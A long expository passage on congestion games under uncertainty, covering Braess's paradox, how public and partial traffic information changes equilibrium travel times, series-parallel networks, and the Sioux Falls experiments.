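| 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

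As the connecting road gets worse, traffic on it falls, as the law implies. Traffic also falls on the edge before it and the edge after it, and rises on the two edges that drivers take instead. The expected travel time of each trip falls, although no road has improved.

How far the cost moves, and in which direction, follows from the linear equations. Within one active set, let yₑ be the change in traffic on edge e for each unit of additional traffic from the origin to the destination. If the mean offsets change by Δbₑ, the equilibrium cost changes by

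ΔC = Σ yₑ·Δbₑ.

This follows from multiplying each edge equation, aₑ·Δxₑ + Δbₑ = Δ(T_w − T_v), by yₑ and adding them up. The right-hand sides add up to ΔC because y carries one unit from the origin to the destination. The terms aₑ·yₑ·Δxₑ add up to zero because aₑ·yₑ is a difference of travel times between the two ends of an edge, and Δx only reroutes drivers, with the same amount entering and leaving each node.

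So an edge's offset counts towards the cost of a trip in proportion to the share of any additional traffic the edge would take. In the two-road example with both roads in use, additional traffic would split evenly, so a blockage that becomes more likely by Δp adds B·Δp/2 to the cost. In Braess's network the connecting road has y = −1. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2023), in *Monotonicity of Equilibria in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, show that everyone on such a network takes the connecting road as total traffic grows from 0 to 1, and that the traffic on that road falls back to 0 as total traffic grows from 1 to 2. If an edge loses traffic as demand grows, its deterioration therefore shortens trips.

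Chen, Wang and Yu (2026), in *A Combinatorial Characterization of Immunity to the Strong Braess Paradox*, call the numbers yₑ response coefficients and ask which networks can have a negative one. For networks with one origin, one destination and no closed loops, they recover the classical result that series-parallel networks are exactly those in which improving a road never lengthens trips, whatever the costs. A network is series-parallel if it can be built from single edges by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side. For every network in this class that is not series-parallel, they construct affine costs, with all slopes and offsets positive, for which lowering a single offset raises the equilibrium cost.

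With several groups of drivers, even a simple layout can produce the effect. In an example by Chen and colleagues, one group chooses between a route over edges a and b and a separate route c. On its own, this group can only gain from an improvement. But if some other drivers must use a and others must use b, improving a can draw the first group onto a and b, which lengthens the trips of the drivers who must use b. Conversely, news that a bridge on a is likely to be closed can shorten those drivers' trips.

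### The potential is concave in the belief, but the cost need not be

Let V(μ) be the minimum of the potential function under belief μ. V is concave, meaning that its graph never lies below a straight line drawn between two of its points. For any fixed division of traffic x, the potential is linear in μ, because only the mean offsets depend on μ. Suppose that μ is halfway between μ₁ and μ₂, and that x is the equilibrium under μ. Then V(μ) is the potential of x at μ, which is the average of its values at μ₁ and μ₂. Those values are at least V(μ₁) and V(μ₂), so V(μ) is at least the average of V(μ₁) and V(μ₂). The same argument works for any other mixture, and it does not need affine costs or a particular kind of network.

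With two states, the slope of V is the total extra delay Σ dₑ·xₑ from two sections back. In Braess's network, this slope is the traffic on the uncertain connecting road, 1 − 2q. As q rises from 0 to 1/2, V rises from 1 to 5/4 while the equilibrium cost falls from 2 to 3/2.

The two functions differ because the potential counts only half of the delay that traffic causes:

C(μ) = V(μ) + Σ aₑ·xₑ²/2.

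The second term can bend upwards. Within one active set, its upward bend cancels the downward bend of V, so C is straight there. In Braess's network with q below 1/2, V is 1 + q − q² and the second term is (1 − q)², which add up to 2 − q. At a kink, either bend can be larger. When road 1 drops out in the two-road example with B = 3, the slope of C falls from 3/2 to 0, so C bends down and is concave. When the connecting road drops out in Braess's network, the slope rises from −1 to 0, so C bends up and is not concave. Public news shortens trips on average if C at the current belief is higher than the average of C over the beliefs the news can lead to, and lengthens them if it is lower.

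The corresponding functions of demand are easier to predict. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019), in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand*, prove that the minimum potential is a convex function of total traffic and that its slope is the equilibrium cost, so the equilibrium cost never falls as demand grows. When the belief changes instead, the slope of V is the extra delay rather than the equilibrium cost, so the concavity of V does not determine the direction of C. Kinks are also more regular when demand changes. *Phase Transitions of the Price-of-Anarchy Function in Multi-Commodity Routing Games* (2023) studies demands that grow in fixed proportion to each other. If the active set on one side of a kink contains the active set on the other, total cost grows faster on the side with the smaller set. The two examples above show that no such rule holds for beliefs.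 In both, the smaller set is the one without the uncertain road, but the slope of the cost on that side of the kink is lower in the first example and higher in the second.

### How many active sets there can be

The number of active sets that occur as p runs from 0 to 1 determines how complicated the response can be. Griesbach and colleagues show that, for m parallel roads and two states, this number is at most of order m³. At any belief, drivers use the roads with the lowest mean offsets, up to some cut-off, so each ranking of the roads by mean offset allows at most m active sets. The ranking changes only where the mean offsets of two roads cross. Each mean offset is a straight line in p, so two roads cross at most once, which gives at most m(m − 1)/2 crossings and m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rankings. The number of active sets is therefore at most m(m(m − 1)/2 + 1). This bound is 460 for ten roads and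 12 for three, while the three-road example above has five active sets.

With k states, the number of rankings is at most of order m^(2k), provided that no belief makes the mean offsets of more than two roads equal. For any fixed k, this bound is polynomial in m.

Other networks can have far more active sets. Klimm and Warode construct them by replacing the connecting road in Braess's network with a smaller copy of the network, then replacing that copy's connecting road with an even smaller copy. In each layer, the two roads that do not get congested are ten times as long as those in the layer inside it.

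Each additional layer doubles the number of active sets. With two layers, the inner network has long roads that cost 1 and the outer network has long roads that cost 10. As total traffic grows from 0 to 6, everyone passes through the inner network, which goes through all its active sets in turn. Between 6 and 20, the outer long roads draw traffic away until the inner network is empty. As it empties, the inner network goes through its sets again in reverse order, but the outer long roads are now also in use, so each combination is new. One layer has four active sets, including the empty one at zero traffic, two layers have eight, and j layers have 2^(j+1).

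In this construction the demand varies and the costs are known. Griesbach and colleagues turn it into an example about beliefs by adding one direct road from the origin to the destination, with no slope and an offset of either 0 or 1. This is the only uncertain road, and its expected cost is the probability that its offset is 1. When this probability is 0, everyone takes the direct road. As it rises, drivers move into the nested network until a trip through it costs as much as the direct road, and traffic there grows steadily. Once the costs are rescaled, that traffic passes through every level at which the active set changes.

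For this to work, the cost of a trip through the nested network must rise strictly with its traffic. In Braess's original network, every trip costs 2 while total traffic grows from 1 to 2, so a small increase in the probability would make traffic jump past that whole range. Griesbach and colleagues therefore give the innermost connecting road a tiny slope. The direct road also has a slope of zero, but according to the carbon-pricing paper, a small enough positive slope there would not change the argument.

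With ten layers, the network has 22 nodes and 42 edges, including the direct road, and at least 2,048 active sets occur as the probability of a single delay goes from 0 to 1. Some questions can be answered without finding all of these sets. By the monotonicity law, traffic on the direct road never increases as its expected cost rises, so one can use binary search to find the smallest probability at which at most a given share of drivers still use it. The carbon-pricing paper proves that this kind of search takes polynomially many steps in the input size, even when the curve has exponentially many pieces.

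With affine costs, the number of intervals is finite, because each set of active edges occurs in only one interval and a network has finitely many sets of edges. With more general costs, Cominetti and colleagues' paper about demand gives examples in which the active set changes infinitely often.

### Finding all the active sets

For two states, Griesbach and colleagues give a recursive algorithm that lists every active set and the interval in which it occurs:

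1. Draw a probability p at random from the interval under study, which at the start is the whole range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the equilibrium at p by minimising the potential, and record the set of active edges.
3. Find the lowest and the highest probability at which this set is still the right one. Each is the solution of a linear program, a problem of minimising or maximising a linear function under linear constraints.
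4. Repeat the procedure on the part of the interval below the lowest probability and on the part above the highest, until nothing is left.

In the two-road example with B = 3, both roads are active at a first draw of p = 0.3. Traffic on road 1 is non-negative up to p = 1/2, so this active set covers beliefs from 0 to 1/2. At a second draw from the remaining beliefs, say p = 0.8, only road 2 is active. That set covers 1/2 to 1, so the algorithm stops.

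The random draw lands on a kink with probability zero. Because each active set occupies a single interval, every draw gives a new set. The running time is therefore polynomial in the size of the network and the number of active sets. For the nested networks it is still enormous, but only because they have so many active sets.

Klimm and Warode follow the curve from one end instead of sampling it. At each step, they use the inverse of the Laplacian to find the direction in which the travel times at the nodes change as demand grows, and follow it until an edge reaches a kink. When a single edge changes, only its weight changes in the Laplacian, so a short formula can update the inverse without recomputing it. If several edges reach a kink at once, the next set is not obvious, and they break ties with a rule similar to one from linear programming. They vary the demand, but moving the belief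 along a line changes only the constants in the same linear equations, so the approach should carry over to two states.

Both methods rely on describing the belief with a single number. With three or more states, the beliefs form a triangle or a higher-dimensional shape, and excluding the region around a sampled belief no longer leaves just two simple pieces to search.

### The Sioux Falls experiment

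To find out how many active sets arise on a less contrived network, Griesbach and colleagues ran their algorithm on the Sioux Falls network, a standard test case in transport research with 24 nodes and 76 one-way links. They sent 100,000 drivers from node 1 to node 19. In the first state, each link's offset was its travel time when empty, and its slope was 0.15 times that travel time divided by the link's capacity. These costs are a linear version of a formula that the US Bureau of Public Roads published in 1964.

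In the second state, a chosen share of the links received new offsets, drawn at random between 1 and 15, and the others kept their old ones. The shares were 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%, with 50 random instances for each. The number of active sets tended to grow with the share of uncertain links. The paper shows the counts in a histogram and describes them as low two-digit numbers. They were small compared with the 76 links even when every link was uncertain, and they showed nothing like the growth found in nested networks.

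In an instance where 80% of the links were uncertain, the equilibrium cost C(μ) looked concave over the whole range of beliefs. Every link that was active when drivers were sure of the second state was also active when they were sure of the first. In another experiment, 200,000 drivers travelled from node 10 to node 20. Each link had its empty travel time in one state, chosen at random, and a random offset between 0 and 15 in the other. C(μ) was not concave in this experiment, because when drivers gave the first state a probability of 0.167 and the second 0.833, the equilibrium cost was below the average of the costs under certainty, weighted by the same probabilities.

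These instances have one origin and one destination, affine costs, and offsets drawn independently for each link. In practice, bad weather tends to slow many nearby roads together, and traffic runs between many origins and destinations. Having several origins and destinations may affect the number of kinks in the equilibrium. In one such example with affine costs, *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games over the Multivariate Demand Space* reports at least 247 kinks as demand grows along a single line, far more than the low two-digit numbers found as the belief changes in Sioux Falls.

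## When better shared information shortens or lengthens trips

Free information can only help a driver who is alone on the roads. But when all drivers receive the same information, the average trip can get shorter, get longer or stay the same, depending on the network and on which roads drivers start or stop using in response.

### Why a lone driver cannot lose

In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information by asking whether a single decision maker would always prefer one to another (Sato and Shimizu 2025). One well-known result is that adding noise to an observation never helps someone who faces no other players, because they can ignore a useless or confusing message. With several players, added noise can help, according to *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014).

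Better information cannot raise a lone driver's expected cost. On empty roads, each route's expected cost is linear in the belief μ, and the driver takes the route with the lowest. The minimum of several linear functions is concave, so its value at the prior is at least its average over the posteriors. In the two-road example with B = 1 and p = 1/2, both roads have an expected cost of 1/2. A driver who learns the state takes road 1 on clear days, at a cost of 0, and road 2 on blocked days, at a cost of 1/2, so the average falls to 1/4.

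With many drivers, each can still ignore the news but cannot stop the others from acting on it. The equilibrium cost C(μ) is the cost of the one division of traffic that no driver wants to leave, and it can exceed the lowest cost that drivers could achieve under belief μ. A planner who could assign drivers to routes after each announcement would minimise the expected total travel time, so Blackwell's argument would hold again. Drivers left to themselves minimise the potential instead. Since its minimum V(μ) is concave, public news never raises the potential on average. But travel time is the potential plus Σ aₑ·xₑ²/2, and news can raise the average of this extra term by more than it lowers the average of V.

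Economists found a similar gap between the private and social value of information outside traffic. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined a community whose members could trade goods but not produce more of them. One person who learned in advance which state would occur could profit by trading on it, but the community should pay nothing for an outsider to tell everyone at once. *Positive value of information in games* (2003) shows that more information benefits every player in a class of games that includes Blackwell's setting. These games have only one combination of payoffs that nobody could improve on without hurting someone else. Routing games rarely have this property, because drivers on a busy road would gain if others left it, and those others might lose.

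### Comparing travel times with and without news

A public signal splits the prior into posteriors whose weighted average is the prior. If signal s occurs with probability P(s) and leads to the posterior μₛ, the average trip takes

Σ P(s)·C(μₛ).

Under full revelation, every posterior is a certainty. Write C(θ) for the equilibrium cost when all drivers know that the state is θ. The average trip then takes

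F(μ) = Σ μ(θ)·C(θ).

With two states, the graph of F is the straight line between the two ends of the graph of C. With three states, it is the flat triangle through the three corners of the graph of C.

C(μ) is the expected equilibrium travel time when drivers share the belief μ, and F(μ) is the expected travel time when they learn the state. Full revelation is the best public signal for every prior if and only if C is at least F at every belief. If C is at least F everywhere, the expected travel time under any signal is at least Σ P(s)·F(μₛ), where P(s) is the probability of signal s and μₛ is the resulting posterior. This sum equals F(μ) because F is linear and the posteriors average to the prior μ. If C is below F at some belief, drivers with that prior have shorter trips on average when they get no signal than when they learn the state.

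A concave C is never below F, so concavity is sufficient. It also guarantees that no public signal, however vague, lengthens trips, and that improving a signal's accuracy never lengthens them.

The radio station from the first section, which issues warnings on 26 days out of 100, illustrates this. Let B = 3 and keep the prior at p = 0.2. Without the radio, the average trip takes 1.05. After a warning, nobody takes road 1 and every trip takes 1.5. On the other days, the expected trip time is about 0.79. The average over all days is 0.975. Full revelation would reduce it to 0.9, so the imperfect broadcasts achieve half of the possible reduction.

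### News that moves traffic but not the average

Fully revealing road conditions can also leave the average cost unchanged. Ambrogio and colleagues prove that this happens if costs are affine, only their offsets are uncertain, and drivers use every route both with no information and with full revelation. The result holds for any network, including those with several origins and destinations.

For one origin and destination, the proof takes the equilibrium traffic x(θ) in each state θ and averages it over the states. Call the result x̄. Since costs are affine, each edge's expected cost at x̄ is

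aₑ·x̄ₑ + b̄ₑ = Σ μ(θ)·(aₑ·xₑ(θ) + bₑ(θ)),

the average of its costs under full revelation. All routes cost the same in every state, so they also cost the same on average, and x̄ is therefore the equilibrium for uninformed drivers. Its cost is the average of the costs under full revelation.

The argument also works if some routes stay empty, as long as the same routes are empty in every state. A route that is never faster than the routes in use is not faster on average either.

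In the two-road example with B = 1 and p = 1/2, the average trip takes 1 whether drivers are uninformed or fully informed. Uninformed drivers split evenly between the roads. With full revelation, 3/4 of drivers take road 1 on clear days, when trips take 3/4, and 1/4 take it on blocked days, when trips take 5/4. On a clear day without news, road 1 takes 1/2 and road 2 takes 1. With news, a quarter of all drivers switch to road 1 and both roads take 3/4, so those who would have taken road 1 anyway lose as much as those who would have taken road 2 gain. The same information cut the lone driver's average trip from 1/2 to 1/4 because no one else crowded the better road.

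The same happens in the example by Ambrogio and colleagues from the second section, where the offset of road 2 is 9/5 + s or 9/5 − s. Informed drivers put a share of 2/5 + s/2 on road 1 in one state and 2/5 − s/2 in the other, but the average cost remains 12/5 for every s up to 4/5. Announcing the state therefore doesn't lower drivers' average cost, although a planner could.

With B = 3 and p = 1/2, the news does change which roads are in use. Uninformed drivers avoid road 1, and their trips always take 3/2. Informed drivers' trips take 3/4 on clear days and 3/2 on blocked days, for an average of 9/8. The whole gain comes from clear days, when uninformed drivers still avoid road 1.

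More generally, in this example information is worthless when B is at most 3/2, because some drivers would take road 1 even if they knew it was blocked. When B is larger, full revelation shortens the average trip by the smaller of

p·(B/2 − 3/4) and (1 − p)·3/4.

This gain is largest at p = 3/(2B), the belief at which road 1 has just emptied. For B = 3, the gain is 3/8 at p = 1/2 and 0.075 at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9.

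### Where full revelation is always best

Griesbach and colleagues study networks with one origin, one destination, and affine costs in which only the offsets are uncertain. They show that full revelation is an optimal public signal for all such costs and all priors if and only if the network is series-parallel.

Their proof that series-parallel networks have this property uses the linear equations from the previous section. For any set of edges, the equations can be solved as if only those edges were active, even if the solution puts negative traffic on a road or leaves a faster route unused. The resulting cost is linear in the belief. They show that in a series-parallel network, whenever a set gives such a faulty solution, some other set gives a lower cost, or the same cost with fewer edges. The equilibrium cost is therefore the lowest of these linear functions, which makes it concave.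 In the two-road example with B = 3, the candidates are 3/4 + 3p/2 for both roads, 1 + 3p for road 1 alone and 3/2 for road 2 alone. The lowest is 3/4 + 3p/2 up to p = 1/2 and 3/2 after that, as computed earlier.

A more direct argument also exists, using a property of series-parallel networks. Let x and y be two divisions of traffic, where x has a positive total at least as large as y's. Then there is a route on which every edge carries some traffic under x, and at least as much as under y. This is obvious for a single edge. If two pieces are joined end to end, the routes through them combine into one. If they are joined side by side, at least one piece has some traffic under x and at least as much as under y, and the route runs through that piece.

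Now let μ be the belief halfway between μ₁ and μ₂, let x, x₁ and x₂ be the three equilibria, and let y be the average of x₁ and x₂. Choose a route P as above. Since every edge of P carries traffic under x, P is a cheapest route under μ, and its cost is C(μ). Hence

C(μ) = cost of P at x under μ
≥ cost of P at y under μ
= ½·(cost of P at x₁ under μ₁) + ½·(cost of P at x₂ under μ₂)
≥ ½·C(μ₁) + ½·C(μ₂).

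The third line uses the affine costs and fixed slopes, as in the proof of the equal-cost result. The last line holds because no route has a cost below the equilibrium cost. The same steps work for any other mixture of beliefs, so C is concave.

For the converse, Griesbach and colleagues show that every network that is not series-parallel contains a stretched copy of Braess's network. They use a characterisation by Richard Duffin: if a return edge is added from the destination to the origin, such a network has two loops that both use the return edge but cross some other edge b in opposite directions. The four outer roads of Braess's network come from these loops, and b is the connecting road. Griesbach and colleagues assign costs of x and 1 to the outer roads, 0 or 1 to b, 0 to the remaining edges of the loops, and a prohibitive cost to all other edges. With these costs, full revelation lengthens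 trips.

### Braess's network with an uncertain connecting road

In this copy, the connecting road costs 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. From the previous section, the equilibrium cost for uninformed drivers is 2 − q when q is at most 1/2, and 3/2 when q is larger. At q = 1/2, uninformed drivers do not use the connecting road, and every trip takes 3/2. Under full revelation, trips take 2 on days when the road is free and 3/2 on other days, an average of 7/4. Full revelation lengthens the average trip for every q strictly between 0 and 1, and the increase is largest at q = 1/2.

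On days when the connecting road costs 1, the news has no effect. On days when it is free, the news leads everyone to take it. A driver who stayed on an outer route on those days would also need 2, because all the other drivers use the edge that costs x. On average, the potential falls from 5/4 to 9/8, as the theory requires, but the other part of the cost, Σ aₑ·xₑ²/2, rises from 1/4 to 5/8.

In the first section, drivers who wrongly thought that the connecting road was closed were also worse off after learning the truth. *Epistemic Horizon Minority Games* (2026) describes the same loss when an announcement reveals a road that drivers did not know existed. The loss can occur even without such gaps in drivers' knowledge of the network, because drivers in the version with an uncertain road lose despite having a correct prior and knowing exactly what the signal means.

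Full revelation can lengthen the average trip by nearly a third. Suppose the connecting road has an offset of 0 on 19 days out of 20 and 10 on the remaining day. Its mean offset of 1/2 is just enough to keep uninformed drivers off it, so their trips take 3/2. With full revelation, trips take 2 on the 19 days and 3/2 on the other, or 1.975 on average.

With affine costs, full revelation is always within a factor of 4/3 of the best public signal, as Griesbach and colleagues point out. In each state, the cost of informed drivers is at most 4/3 of the system optimum, by the bound on the price of anarchy, and drivers with less information cannot do better than that optimum.

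The possible gain from informing drivers, unlike the possible loss, is unbounded. Suppose two parallel roads each have slope 1, and one of them, equally likely to be either, has an extra delay of 9. Uninformed drivers split evenly and have an average travel time of 5, while informed drivers all take the clear road and have a travel time of 1. Increasing the extra delay raises the uninformed average without limit but doesn't change the informed travel time. Someone who knew only that a network's costs are affine would thus risk a modest loss for a possibly large gain by telling drivers everything.

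### Vague news can hurt where full news helps

If C is above F but not concave, full revelation is best, yet some partial information is worse than none. In one example, every driver crosses Braess's network and the two-road network one after the other. On half of all days, a storm raises the cost of the connecting road from 0 to 1 and blocks road 1, which adds B = 4 to its cost.

| Believed probability of a storm | Cost of the Braess part | Cost of the two-road part | Cost of the whole trip |
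|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| 3/8 | 1.625 | 1.5 | 3.125 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

With no information, trips take 3. With full revelation, they take 2.75 on clear days and 3 on stormy days, or 2.875 on average. If the weather service instead warns drivers on 40% of stormy days and never on clear ones, a warning comes on one day in five, and trips on those days take 3. On the other days, the probability of a storm falls to 3/8 and trips take 3.125, so the overall average is 3.1.

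When there is no warning, a quarter of drivers are reassured enough to return to the connecting road, which slows everyone down. Drivers are still too worried to use road 1, the only place where good news would have helped.

De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1991) found the same pattern in an early study that questioned whether driver information reduces congestion. In their model of the morning rush hour, commuters choose a departure time and one of two routes, whose capacities vary at random. Telling everyone the exact capacities lowers expected travel costs, but imperfect information may not, because it can lead drivers to change their departure times in ways that worsen congestion.

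### Several groups, curved costs and uncertain slopes

The series-parallel theorem does not extend to drivers with different sets of routes, even on two parallel roads. In an example by Griesbach and colleagues, half of the drivers must take road 1 and the other half can take either road. There are two equally likely states. In the first, road 1 costs x and road 2 costs 1. In the second, road 1 costs x + 1 and road 2 costs 1/2.

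Uninformed drivers expect travel times of x + 1/2 on road 1 and 3/4 on road 2, so all who have a choice take road 2. Their trips take 3/4 on average, and trips on road 1 take 1 on average, so the overall average is 7/8. With full revelation, everyone takes road 1 in the first state, and each trip takes 1. In the second state, the drivers with a choice take road 2 and their trips take 1/2, while the other drivers' trips take 3/2. The overall average is 1 in each state.

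The average trip for drivers with a choice takes 3/4 with or without the news. The others cannot act on the news, and their average trip lengthens from 1 to 5/4 because in the first state it leads more drivers to take their road.

The theorem can also fail when costs curve upwards. Suppose two roads each cost x², and one of them, equally likely to be either, has an extra delay of 1. Informed drivers all take the clear road, and each has a cost of 1. Uninformed drivers split evenly and have an expected cost of 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. The direct proof above fails at the step that averages the costs of the two equilibria. With this curve, a road that is full on one day and empty on the next has an average traffic cost of 1/2, but the same road at half its traffic every day costs only 1/4. Information makes traffic swing between the roads, and with steep enough curves the added traffic cost outweighs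 the benefit of avoiding the delay. With affine costs, these two traffic costs are equal.

Uncertain slopes have a similar effect. In another two-road example by Griesbach and colleagues, road 1 costs 1 and road 2 costs x in the first state, while road 1 costs x and road 2 costs 2 in the second. If the state is fully revealed, everyone takes road 2 in the first state and road 1 in the second, so every trip costs 1. If the second state has probability 1/4, uninformed drivers split evenly and each road has an expected cost of 7/8.

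These counterexamples matter in practice because real cities have many origins and destinations, the standard formulas for travel time curve upwards, and lane closures change how steeply travel time rises with traffic. The theorem answers the question for one simple model, and none of its conditions can simply be dropped.

### When demand is the unknown

Drivers may know the roads well but not how many others will be out. In the example by Griesbach and colleagues from the second section, one road's cost equals its traffic and the other always costs 5/6. Total traffic is 1 on busy days and 1/2 on quiet days. Uninformed drivers all take the first road, and the average cost is 5/8, counting people who stay at home as 0. If everyone learns the level of demand, a sixth of the drivers move to the other road on busy days, and each trip then takes 5/6 instead of 1. Nothing changes on quiet days,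 so the average cost falls to 13/24, or about 0.54.

The series-parallel theorem also holds when demand is uncertain, so full revelation is always optimal if and only if the network is series-parallel. The direct proof needs only a change of variable. Let M₁ be the mean of total traffic d(θ) under the belief, and M₂ the mean of its square. If a share x of people choose an edge, its expected cost is a·M₂·x + b·M₁. Substituting y = M₂·x gives a·y + b·M₁, and the total of y is M₂. Both M₁ and M₂ are linear in the belief, so the averaging works as before.

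Outside this class, the loss can be small. Griesbach and colleagues study a Braess network in which two roads cost x, two cost 1/2 and the connecting road costs 1/20. Demand is 2/5 or 1 with equal probability. The average cost is 0.665 with no information and 0.670 with full revelation. A signal that partly reveals demand lowers it to 0.655.

They also tested how often full revelation fails on realistic maps of Sioux Falls, Eastern Massachusetts and four districts of Berlin, none of which is series-parallel. For each map they drew 40 origin-destination pairs, used a linear version of the standard travel-time formula, and set demand to either its full level or a fifth of it, with equal probability. Full revelation was the best public signal in every instance on five of the maps and in 98% of instances on the sixth. The equilibrium cost was not concave in 9% to 22% of the instances on each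 map, so full revelation is often best even where the theorem gives no guarantee.

The gains were small, however. Uninformed drivers' average costs were about 0.4% to 0.6% higher than under the best signal and 1.3% to 2% above the system optimum, so the best signal closed roughly a third of the gap to the optimum. All traffic in each instance ran between a single pair of points, which rules out the kind of harm that news caused in the example with two groups. The offsets were also known. In the previous section's Sioux Falls experiment, where they were uncertain, the cost did dip below the line F, and drivers with a prior at that point would have been better off without the news.

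All of these comparisons assume that drivers have settled into the equilibrium for each announcement. *Congestion Information and Efficiency* reports a laboratory experiment on congestion in which informing all users was counterproductive at first. As participants adjusted, outcomes became more efficient than with no information.

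## When drivers hold different information

Some drivers check a navigation app, some listen to the radio, and others just take their usual road. In the previous section, all drivers received the same news, so each could work out where the others would go. Drivers with different sources cannot do this, because the traffic they will meet depends on news they have not heard.

### Beliefs about the road and about other drivers

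Suppose drivers belong to groups, and each group has its own information service, which sends all its subscribers the same signal. A group's strategy specifies how its traffic divides among the routes for each signal it might receive. A group without a service divides its traffic the same way every day.

These strategies form a Bayesian Wardrop equilibrium if, after every signal, each group uses only routes with the lowest expected cost given that signal. To work out this expected cost, a group needs beliefs about both the state and the signals the other groups received, since those signals determine the rest of the traffic.

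In the two-road example with p = 1/2, suppose two radio stations each report the condition of road 1 correctly on three days out of four, with independent errors. A driver who hears "blocked" on the first station believes that road 1 is blocked with probability 3/4. The probability that the second station also reported "blocked" is then 3/4·3/4 + 1/4·1/4 = 5/8. If both stations instead relied on the same traffic reporter and always agreed, the driver would still believe that road 1 is blocked with probability 3/4, but would be certain that everyone else had heard the same warning. The driver should then expect more traffic on road 2, so the same belief about the road can lead to a different choice.

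### One potential function for all groups

Wu and colleagues prove that this game still has a potential function. Let π(θ, s) be the prior probability that the state is θ and the groups receive the combination of signals s, and let xₑ(s) be the traffic on edge e when they do. For affine costs with uncertain offsets, the potential is

Φ = Σ π(θ, s)·(aₑ·xₑ(s)²/2 + bₑ(θ)·xₑ(s)),

where the sum runs over all states, combinations of signals and edges.

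Suppose that one group changes its strategy for one of its signals, say "blocked", by moving a small amount of traffic ε from route P to route Q. This changes the traffic in every combination in which the group hears "blocked". Adding up the effects, the potential changes by about

ε·P(blocked signal)·(expected cost of Q − expected cost of P),

where both expectations are conditional on the signal. The factor P(blocked signal) is why Wu and colleagues call this a weighted potential. It is positive, so the potential falls exactly when the group gains from the move, and the strategies that minimise the potential are the Bayesian Wardrop equilibria.

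The proof of uniqueness for a shared belief also works when drivers hold different information. For each combination of signals, the traffic on every edge is unique, so each group's expected cost is unique too. The groups' routes may not be unique, because two groups can swap routes without changing the traffic on any edge.

The argument relies on the common prior, because the same probabilities π(θ, s) must describe every group's expected costs. A weighted potential requires that, on each edge, group A's traffic raises B's expected cost, multiplied by B's weight, at the same rate as B's traffic raises A's expected cost, multiplied by A's weight. Suppose three roads run in parallel, and both groups know that the costs of roads 2 and 3 have slope 2, but A expects road 1 to have slope 1 and B expects slope 3. Roads 2 and 3 require equal weights, while road 1 requires A's weight to be three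 times B's, so no weights satisfy both conditions.

A common prior is sufficient for a potential to exist, but not always necessary. If two groups without private signals disagree only about the expected offsets, the game still has a potential, the sum over edges of aₑ·xₑ²/2 + Σᵢ bₑⁱ·xₑⁱ, where xₑⁱ is group i's traffic on edge e and bₑⁱ is the offset it expects. Disagreement about slopes is more serious. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, cite earlier work showing that even the equilibrium costs may not be unique when groups assign different cost functions to the same edge.

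### Informing some of the drivers

In the simplest case, one group of drivers learns the state and the other knows only the prior. In the two-road example with B = 1 and p = 1/2, let λ be the share of informed drivers.

When λ is small, all informed drivers take road 1 on clear days and road 2 on blocked days. If u is the uninformed traffic on road 1, that road carries u + λ on clear days and u on blocked days. For the uninformed to be willing to use both roads, the expected costs must be equal:

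u + λ/2 + 1/2 = 3/2 − u − λ/2.

This gives u = (1 − λ)/2, so the uninformed drivers split evenly, and each has an expected cost of 1. Each informed driver has a cost of (1 + λ)/2 on clear days and 1 + λ/2 on blocked days, an average of 3/4 + λ/2.

This continues until λ = 1/2, where the two roads take equally long on every day. If more than half of the drivers are informed, only half of all traffic responds to the news. The other informed drivers gain nothing by responding, and everyone's travel time is 1.

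| Informed share λ | Traffic on road 1, clear days | Traffic on road 1, blocked days | Cost for the informed | Cost for the uninformed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 (a single driver) | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | 0.8125 | 1 | 0.977 |
| 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.969 |
| 3/8 | 0.6875 | 0.3125 | 0.9375 | 1 | 0.977 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
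| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | none | 1 |

For λ ≤ 1/2, the average cost is 1 − λ/4 + λ²/2, which reaches its minimum of 31/32 at λ = 1/4. This minimum is also the cost of the system optimum. A planner who could see the state would put 5/8 of the traffic on road 1 on clear days and 3/8 on blocked days, and the traffic splits the same way when a quarter of the drivers are informed. The average cost is no lower when all drivers are informed than when none are.

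This is because a driver who becomes informed saves 1/4 − λ/2 but joins the already informed drivers on the better road, adding a combined λ/2 to their trips. At λ = 1/4, the gain and the harm are both 1/8. Above that, the harm is larger, but drivers still gain individually from learning the state.

Informing a quarter of the drivers matches the optimum exactly only when p = 1/2. For other values of p, each informed driver saves p(1 − p)(1 − 2λ) compared with an uninformed one, so 1/4 is still the best share to inform, and it lowers the average cost by p(1 − p)/8. The planner could lower it by 1/32 for any p. At p = 0.2, informing a quarter of the drivers saves 0.02 out of a possible 0.031.

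Liu, Amin and Schwartz (2016), in *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Congestion Games*, study a main road prone to incidents and a slower alternative, and find two thresholds for the share of drivers who are informed. Above the first, informed drivers no longer have an advantage. Above the second, which is the same or lower, informing more drivers no longer reduces the average cost. When the share is between the two thresholds, here 1/4 and 1/2, uninformed drivers would like to have the information, but giving it to them raises the average cost.

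### When the slope is uncertain

In the two-road example, informed drivers neither help nor hurt uninformed ones. Only the offset is uncertain, so a road's expected cost depends only on its average traffic. Uninformed drivers adjust to keep the averages level, so their expected cost stays at 1.

In the example that Wu and colleagues use to motivate their theory, an incident instead changes the slope. As in the second section, both routes take 20 when empty, route 2 has slope 2, and route 1 has slope 1 on normal days and 3 after an incident. The probability of an incident is 0.2. If nobody is informed, 10/17 of the drivers take route 1 and every trip takes about 20.82.

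The informed again avoid the route with the incident, and they keep an advantage until their share reaches

2·(1/(1 + 2) − 1/(3 + 2)) = 4/15.

Doubling the two fractions gives the shares of drivers who would take route 1 if everyone knew the state: 2/3 on normal days and 2/5 after an incident. The threshold is the difference between these shares, and it does not depend on how likely an incident is. The first informed driver's cost is about 20.64. Once the informed share reaches the threshold, every driver's cost is about 20.77.

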